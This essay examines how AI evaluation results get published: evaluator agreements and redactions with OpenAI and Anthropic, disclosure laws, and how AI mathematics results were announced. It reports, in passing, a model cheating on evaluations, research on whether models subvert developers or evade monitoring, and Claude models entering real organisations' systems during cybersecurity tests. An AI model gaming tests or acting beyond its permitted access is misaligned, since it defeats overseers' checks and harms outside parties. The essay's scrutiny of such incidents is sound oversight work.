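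A pass doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent, conscious or able to do a person's job. In the 2026 study, judges tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures how human a machine seems to the judges, which depends on what they expect of people and of machines. Those expectations will change, so a model that passes one year could fail the next.

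Failing a Turing-style test doesn't prove that a system lacks ability either. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems that described pictures most accurately were not always the best at passing for human. If most people mistake a hard-to-see dog in a photograph for a wolf, a system that says "wolf" imitates people well but is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the test deserves. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines have now passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats the result as only one piece of evidence about their intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a proposal in *Science* to stop judging AI mainly by how well it imitates, matches or replaces people. But the public has good reason to want the results for the narrower question of whether a stranger in a chat window might be a machine, because the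 test measures the relevant ability, imitation.

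## How developers, outside evaluators and the law decide what is published

Jones and Bergen could post every transcript of their Turing tests because they used publicly available models and needed no company's permission. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model or read a developer's internal data usually has to sign an agreement first, and its terms can determine what the public will learn.

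METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers had published the weights, so METR could run them without their permission. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse METR access to its next model.

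### Approval rights

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated too often for a reliable score, opened with a note on independence. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. In exchange, METR got information that customers don't, such as the raw text of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about its internal practices.

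METR explained in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing not only trade secrets but also conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would look only for confidential material, and METR wrote that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

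METR was probably as candid as it wanted to be, but its conclusions about Sol were mostly reassuring. It didn't think the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the critical threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, so no alarming result ever tested the informal understanding. OpenAI had to approve the footnote too, including the statement that OpenAI's review had changed nothing important.

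A notice about approval rights is still useful, and more so if it also covers what the developer removed. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a danger in 20. Developers strike the troubling conclusion from 10 of those 20 reports, and for honest reasons of confidentiality they strike a conclusion from 10 of the 80 harmless ones. The public then sees 90 reassuring reports and can't tell which 10 (11%) omit a danger. If evaluators mark every report that lost a conclusion, half of the 20 marked reports omit a danger but none of the 70 unmarked reassuring ones does, which mostly benefits the honest developers whose reports are unmarked.

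This works only if evaluators use the notice every time. METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included the same notice and added that OpenAI's approval right applied to no other report on METR's website. Readers could therefore treat METR's earlier reports as free of such a right. By June 2026, at least one other METR report was also subject to an approval right.

### Redactions that readers can see

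METR used a different arrangement for its first study of several developers at once, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR, it wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public version. METR stated at the top of the public version that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

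That statement is more useful than a notice about approval rights because readers learn how much the missing material matters, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

In October 2026, METR published proposals for assessing three things inside AI companies: whether models are misaligned, whether the company could catch a model trying to do serious harm, and how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR also set out its approach to transparency, which it applied in two reports on Anthropic the next month. Under this approach, a developer can redact its secrets but can't hide that it has done so.

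A right to criticise redactions is of little use if the evaluator never exercises it, so it is reassuring that METR has both approved and criticised Anthropic's disclosures. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. A survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

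METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, based on other evidence, including its own tests. It also published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that took account of planned changes, and explained the differences in an appendix. Other evaluators should do the same, because developers often comment on drafts and publishing both versions lets readers see what changed afterwards.

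The table shows how the arrangements differ, including one that OpenAI made in November 2026 with Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

| Work | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the whole text, and block conclusions that depend on non-public information | That the approval right exists, if the developer approves the notice |
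| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Approve the use of non-public evidence | Whether missing information was important |
| METR on research at Anthropic | Remove non-public information | That it did so, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Ask for the removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to check them |

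The 2025 review of 12 developers' safety policies found no promise to let outside evaluators report without suppression. The newer agreements offer some of this protection, but they protect evaluators' conclusions better than the evidence behind them. The study of Anthropic shows how much difference that makes.

### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied the speed-up from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

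春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic could not veto the conclusions, but it could and did remove much of the evidence for them.

The redactions affected some findings much more than others.

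| METR's finding | What the public can see of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising | An index of benchmark scores, which gives 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AI caused a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | A judgement that METR called substantially uncertain |
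| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

Outsiders can partly assess the first finding from public figures. The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A careful reader with only the public figures might guess about 1.5 and would struggle to rule out 1.1. METR is more confident in a figure near 2 partly because it has evidence that the reader can't see.

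The third finding matters most for the future, because a bottleneck could stop the acceleration even if the first two findings are right. Readers also have to take it almost entirely on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Redacting such evidence does more harm than redacting clear evidence, because other experts might well interpret it differently.

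In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also notes that Anthropic let METR include scores from unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He says most people at METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is modest evidence for the finding because the evaluators weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But people who spend 11 weeks among a company's staff may also absorb the staff's views.

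Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is a version of the race argument. It has some merit, because details of how a leading company divides its computing power could save a competitor months of work. But those details are also commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about profits would redact the same passages and could give the same reason. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from what it removed.

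### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic had already published its own estimate of the acceleration in a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and gave a central estimate of just below 2 in the private one. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

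METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" is as accurate for 1.2 as for 1.97, and people would make very different decisions based on those two figures. Rounding to "about 2" would have revealed no method, and it is hard to see how a competitor could have used it.

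The difference mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's longer study, Cotra thought the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Neither judgement shows that Anthropic tried to deceive anyone, but a reader of the public version in August could not tell how close the models were to the threshold. The public learnt this only because METR had read both versions and was free to describe how they differed.

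### The request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's study. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he gave the company until 4 December to hand over the full text or explain each redaction.

Anthropic did neither. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the last day that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

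Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't prevent a company from showing it privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened his concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. White's reason for refusing is what competitors would do with the information, but they wouldn't see a confidential copy. The copy could leak, and it would be less secure with a committee of politicians than on METR's laptops. That risk would justify conditions, such as letting the committee's technical adviser read the report in Anthropic's office, more than it justifies refusal.

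Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that the redactions had a downside, which many companies would have denied. Its agreement with METR is weaker support for the findings than it may seem, because news that a company's AI is speeding up its research alarms regulators but also impresses investors.

Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they have no practical way to punish a foreign company that refuses. The US Congress has stronger powers. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, proposes that it subpoena Anthropic, legally compelling the company to hand over what it knows. A subpoena would let officials see the evidence, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone else see it.

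### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger assessment by outsiders, including evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company.

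Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four evaluators are good choices and that OpenAI deserves praise for acting without being forced to, but that the agreements clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, which is much less access than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that other critics objected to the restrictions on access.

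The practical difference is who decides where to look. METR's first assessment for OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, but it won't find the worst problem if that problem is in a different run. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow a clue from one project to the next.

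A narrow scope also lets evaluators examine one run thoroughly and makes it clear to readers exactly what the conclusion covers. OpenAI may widen the scope after the pilot, as Mowshowitz hopes. Until then, a headline such as "Outside experts find no sign of misalignment at OpenAI" would go far beyond what the assessment could support.

Apollo Research published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. The staff will assess, for example, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. Each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

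Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for permission. The rule is a reasonable protection against mistaken or careless remarks, since one person's memory is poor evidence, but it also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. The right to disclose a refusal limits the harm. Unlike silence in Dye's model, a disclosed refusal is unambiguous, because outsiders would know that Apollo had asked and OpenAI had said no.

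Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

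### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is why a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 attracted so much attention. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The Associated Press reported OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts of the firings. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications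 about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff, none of which is public.

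Whoever is right, other employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying little. OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing the rules for conversations with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who answers their questions in good faith. Evaluators could then report whether staff had seemed free to talk.

### What the law requires

Outside evaluators may publish only what their contracts allow. A few laws now require developers to publish certain information, but most of them require developers to tell authorities much more than the public.

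| Rule | What the public gets | What goes only to authorities | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and risk assessment where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Technical documents with test results, on request; under the code, a full model report; serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
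| California: SB 53 | A safety framework; with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company; critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Information about safety protocols | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
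| White House Accord (voluntary) | No announced deadline for publishing results | No announced duty to report results | Signed on 29 September 2026; outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the European Union, with extra duties for the most powerful. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model subject to the extra duties, including its evaluations and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The public version can be much shorter, because the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict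 their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code also has the strongest protection for outside evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, unless publishing the findings would make a serious risk worse. An approval right like OpenAI's over the Sol report has no such limit. But the code's protection covers only tests of models already on the market, so it wouldn't have helped METR publish internal data about Anthropic's research.

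California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

SB 53 has a sensible rule on redactions. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is close to what METR negotiated by contract, and the requirement to keep the original is a useful addition. The rule applies only to the developer's own documents, so an outside evaluator still needs a contract to get the same openness for its report.

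The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be difficult to use against a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2", which was consistent with the company's central estimate. Rules against lying are a poor way to make companies choose the most informative true statement. Requiring them to publish the estimate with its range would work better.

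SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee is on safer legal ground reporting a concern to a government office than to the outside experts best able to understand it.

New York's RAISE Act overlaps heavily with California's SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. California allows 15 days in most cases, and 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state is setting up an office to oversee developers.

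The White House Accord is the least demanding of the four, since nobody can be fined for breaking it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to form internal safety teams. A company could do both without publishing any new test results.

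Sending results only to authorities keeps them from criminals and competitors, but it leaves the public dependent on officials. California requires private reports on models that companies use internally, including those METR examined at Anthropic. Californians could learn more about how much those models were speeding up research from METR's voluntary study, even with most of the evidence missing, than from anything the law required Anthropic to publish.

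### Access is not evidence

In September 2026, after several companies had promised access to outsiders, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* raised the question of how to make the results useful. Access lets an evaluator see something, but the public has evidence only if the evaluator looks in the right place, interprets what it finds correctly and can show enough of it for others to challenge its interpretation.

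METR's work at Anthropic met the first of these conditions about as well as any outside study so far. The other two are harder to meet. Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, which isn't much for judging an entire company's research. And the few people who saw the evidence weren't sure what it meant. Letting a second team read the same material and publish its own conclusion would now help more than giving the same small team more access. If the two teams disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was weak without seeing it.

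Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can narrow the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know, while protecting information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. It says evaluators must be expert and independent, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Embedded evaluation is a reasonable substitute for publication when the evaluator's conclusion is simple and the evidence is clear. It works less well for scientific questions that experts haven't settled, which is why Cotra wants the basis for such conclusions to be public.

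Developers and evaluators could also agree on which main figures to publish before the work starts, when neither knows whether the results will be flattering. For example, Anthropic could have agreed in July to publish its central estimate of the acceleration and the range around it, whatever the results. It would have been much harder to object at that stage because the numbers looked bad.

Redactions should also have an end date where possible. Knowing how a company divided its computing power in 2026 will be of little use to a competitor in 2029, but it will still help researchers check whether METR was right. The Sol agreement partly did this by letting METR freely publish any part of its evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. A fixed date would be better, because under that agreement the evidence stays hidden as long as the developer says nothing.

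## When and how to announce a result

After a developer and an evaluator agree on what to publish, someone still has to choose a date and write the announcement. These choices determine whether outsiders check the result before or after most people hear about it. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had reached a "historic milestone", and critics checked the claim afterwards.

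### Press releases in health science

Some of the best evidence on how announcements shape the news comes from medicine. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, studied 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with the resulting news stories, of which there were 668. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for example by claiming that wine causes stress when the article reported only a correlation.

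| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News that contained it when the release did | News that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories exaggerated causal claims 81% of the time when the press release did and 18% of the time when it didn't. Those are odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 0.2 to 1, so the odds of an exaggerated story were about 20 times as high after an exaggerated release. Roughly 105 of the 261 stories about correlations exaggerated the causal claim. If the 18% rate had applied to all of them, about 47 would have.

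The study can't show that sober press releases would have brought that improvement. If an exciting finding tempts both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, some journalists would have done so anyway. The journal articles may also contain exaggerations, which this method would miss.

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerating in a press release attracts news coverage. In each of the three categories, exaggerated releases made the news about seven percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. But the confidence intervals extended above 20 points, so the study couldn't rule out a benefit large enough to matter to a press office.

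*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), a later experiment, tested cause and effect more directly. Nine British press offices sent researchers 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which changes to suggest. They suggested claims that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, a sentence explaining what the type of study could show for others, and both for a third group. For a control group, they suggested a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

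The researchers then read 2,257 news items. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of the news from releases assigned to have their claims improved, and in 52% of the rest. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%. In both groups, 55% of releases received news coverage.

The effect was small partly because the experiment changed little. Of the 144 press releases assigned to get more accurate claims, 55 already had accurate ones and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices accepted a new main claim in 35 of the other 59 and refused it in 24.

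When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they actually said, the gap was much larger. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after an accurate release and 32% after an inaccurate one. This comparison is not randomized, so careful press offices may have had stories that were easier to report well. Caveats were also often lost, as only 20% of the news explained what the type of study could prove when the release had done so. An important limit is therefore safer inside the main claim than in a separate sentence further down.

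The finding about coverage is the least likely to carry over to AI. Universities need journalists to reach the public, but AI companies can post to millions of people directly. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) shows a count of 15.2 million views within a day for OpenAI's post about its October 2026 mathematics results. An exaggerated post can reach a large audience before any reporter sees it. Health releases also describe a peer-reviewed article that reporters can read, while an AI company's announcement may be the only document available.

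Reporters covering AI probably rely on the wording they are given, as health reporters do. Press officers may respond to scrutiny. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstatement fell after a 2014 study of health news appeared, though this could have been natural fluctuation.

### Gold medals at the Olympiad

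The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered.

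The companies gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked about timing:

- Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the IMO Board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July.
- Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the board wanted companies to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim.
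- Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company wasn't in touch with the IMO as an organisation. He had told one organiser about the result, who asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony.

These accounts are compatible if the board made its request only to the companies working with it. OpenAI announced on 19 July, nine days before the date Harmonic gave. Brown said the ceremony had finished by then, but *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that an IMO coordinator disputed his account. Google followed on 21 July and had permission, according to a statement from Hassabis that Willison reproduced. Harmonic planned to keep to 28 July. An agreed date is hard to maintain once a company outside the agreement has announced its result and received the press coverage.

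IMO coordinators graded and certified Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its model's proofs independently and agree unanimously on a score. Nothing suggests that the medallists were lenient, but OpenAI chose them, so the public had better evidence for Google's score than for OpenAI's when each was announced.

Even a certified score can be a poor headline. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The medals, though real, were therefore weak evidence of how much the models had improved. More careful grading couldn't have fixed this, but a sentence about the problems' difficulty would have helped.

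### "Listed as open"

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim became stronger between the two posts.

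Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and mostly deleted their posts.

Finding ten overlooked solutions was useful, and an accurate post could have said so. One email to Bloom would have prevented the error. Checking only the mathematics wouldn't have caught it, because the solutions were correct. The checker had to know what "open" meant on that site.

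Deleting the posts was also a poor correction. It stopped new readers from being misled, but people who had already seen the claim got no notice that it was false. A reply to the original post would have reached more of them.

OpenAI handled later results better. In February 2026 it published its model's answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems, as "proof attempts", and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May it announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about distances between points. Shein (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that external mathematicians had already reviewed the work. Bloom was one of nine who checked it, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*.

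### Ten results in August

Proofs have since become easier to check. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an early version of Astra, each with a Lean proof.

OpenAI's mathematics was right, but the company had to change a sentence in its announcement, which first said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs relied on recent ideas without properly citing them (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Stephen Miller said that the result on packing balls in high dimensions used an argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016. Francesco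 Fournier-Facio traced the key step of another proof to papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the "big PR machine".

Readers also disagreed about the cost. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American read this as the total, while Willison (2026) read it as the limit for each problem, which could make the total ten times as high. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

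The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already warned about missing credit and about companies announcing results through press releases and blog posts, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said an unreleased model had produced almost all the results, each from a single agent and a single prompt (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

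The best-known paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros all have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. In a *New York Times* article that The Straits Times reprinted as *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

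Many mathematicians were impressed and worried. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments within days. Tim Santens, who had thought the zeta result "complete science fiction", expected mathematics to need a massive transformation. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique from his own work in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) pointed out that the group didn't speak for the whole field. He thought that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. He is right about permission, but the more serious complaint is that a company can produce papers much faster than other people can read them.

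Lean reduced that burden a good deal. By 8 October OpenAI had revised more than a dozen papers and withdrawn three over a sign error, leaving 719. About 300 of these had Lean proofs, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026). At a week each, the other 419 would take one expert more than eight years to read. OpenAI could have released the machine-checked results first and the others in batches, as specialists became available.

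Machine checking saves the most work on long proofs. The zeta paper has 199 pages, but its main statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function. A mathematician can read those nine lines to see what the theorem claims and let the computer check the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No referee could read that much, so without a machine check the announcement would have come years before anyone could confirm it.

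OpenAI also gave the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000, which it hadn't done in August. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved. The success rate was therefore about 9% if partial results count and about 6% if they don't. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

### What a proof lets readers check

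Marcus objected that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its procedure, so nobody could tell whether the model's ability would extend beyond mathematics. The objection is sound for the model but doesn't affect the theorems, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how someone found it. A benchmark score, though, means little without the test conditions.

| Question | Machine-checked proof | Benchmark score |
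|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the result without the model? | Yes, by running Lean and reading the statement | No, they need the model, the questions and the settings |
| Does human help change the result? | The theorem is still true | The score may be too high |
| Does it matter if the answer was in the training data? | The theorem is still true, but the model may not have discovered it | The score may be too high |
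| Does it show how often the model succeeds? | Only if the developer reports every attempt | Yes, for questions like those in the test |
| Does it show whether the result is new or important? | No, experts have to judge | No, experts have to judge |

An announcement about AI mathematics usually combines two claims, that a theorem is true and that a model found it in a certain way. Lean settles the first, but readers still largely have to trust the company on the second, which is where all the errors over the Erdős problems and the August results occurred. Developers should therefore state the claims separately and give evidence for each.

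### When a test causes harm

Developers can usually wait for someone to check a theorem or a benchmark score before announcing it. They have less time if the test itself has harmed someone, because the victims may need to protect themselves.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and two later posts give the order of events.

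| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Began its review and stopped all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Identified the three incidents |
| 27 July | Notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and the three organisations, one of which it had not yet managed to reach by 30 July |
| 30 July | Told the public which models were involved, what had caused the incidents and what damage they had done, but not which organisations they had affected |
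| 31 August | Described new safeguards and said that the models' behaviour was partly to blame |
| 9 September | Disclosed a fourth incident, from January, corrected its July explanation and released a transcript of one incident |

Telling the affected organisations three days before the public was sensible. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything themselves. Withholding the organisations' names protected them, and most readers didn't need to know the names. OpenAI's disclosure also helped people unconnected to it, because Anthropic might not otherwise have looked for the incidents.

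The July post explained the models' behaviour less well. Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favoured Anthropic. By September, after experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

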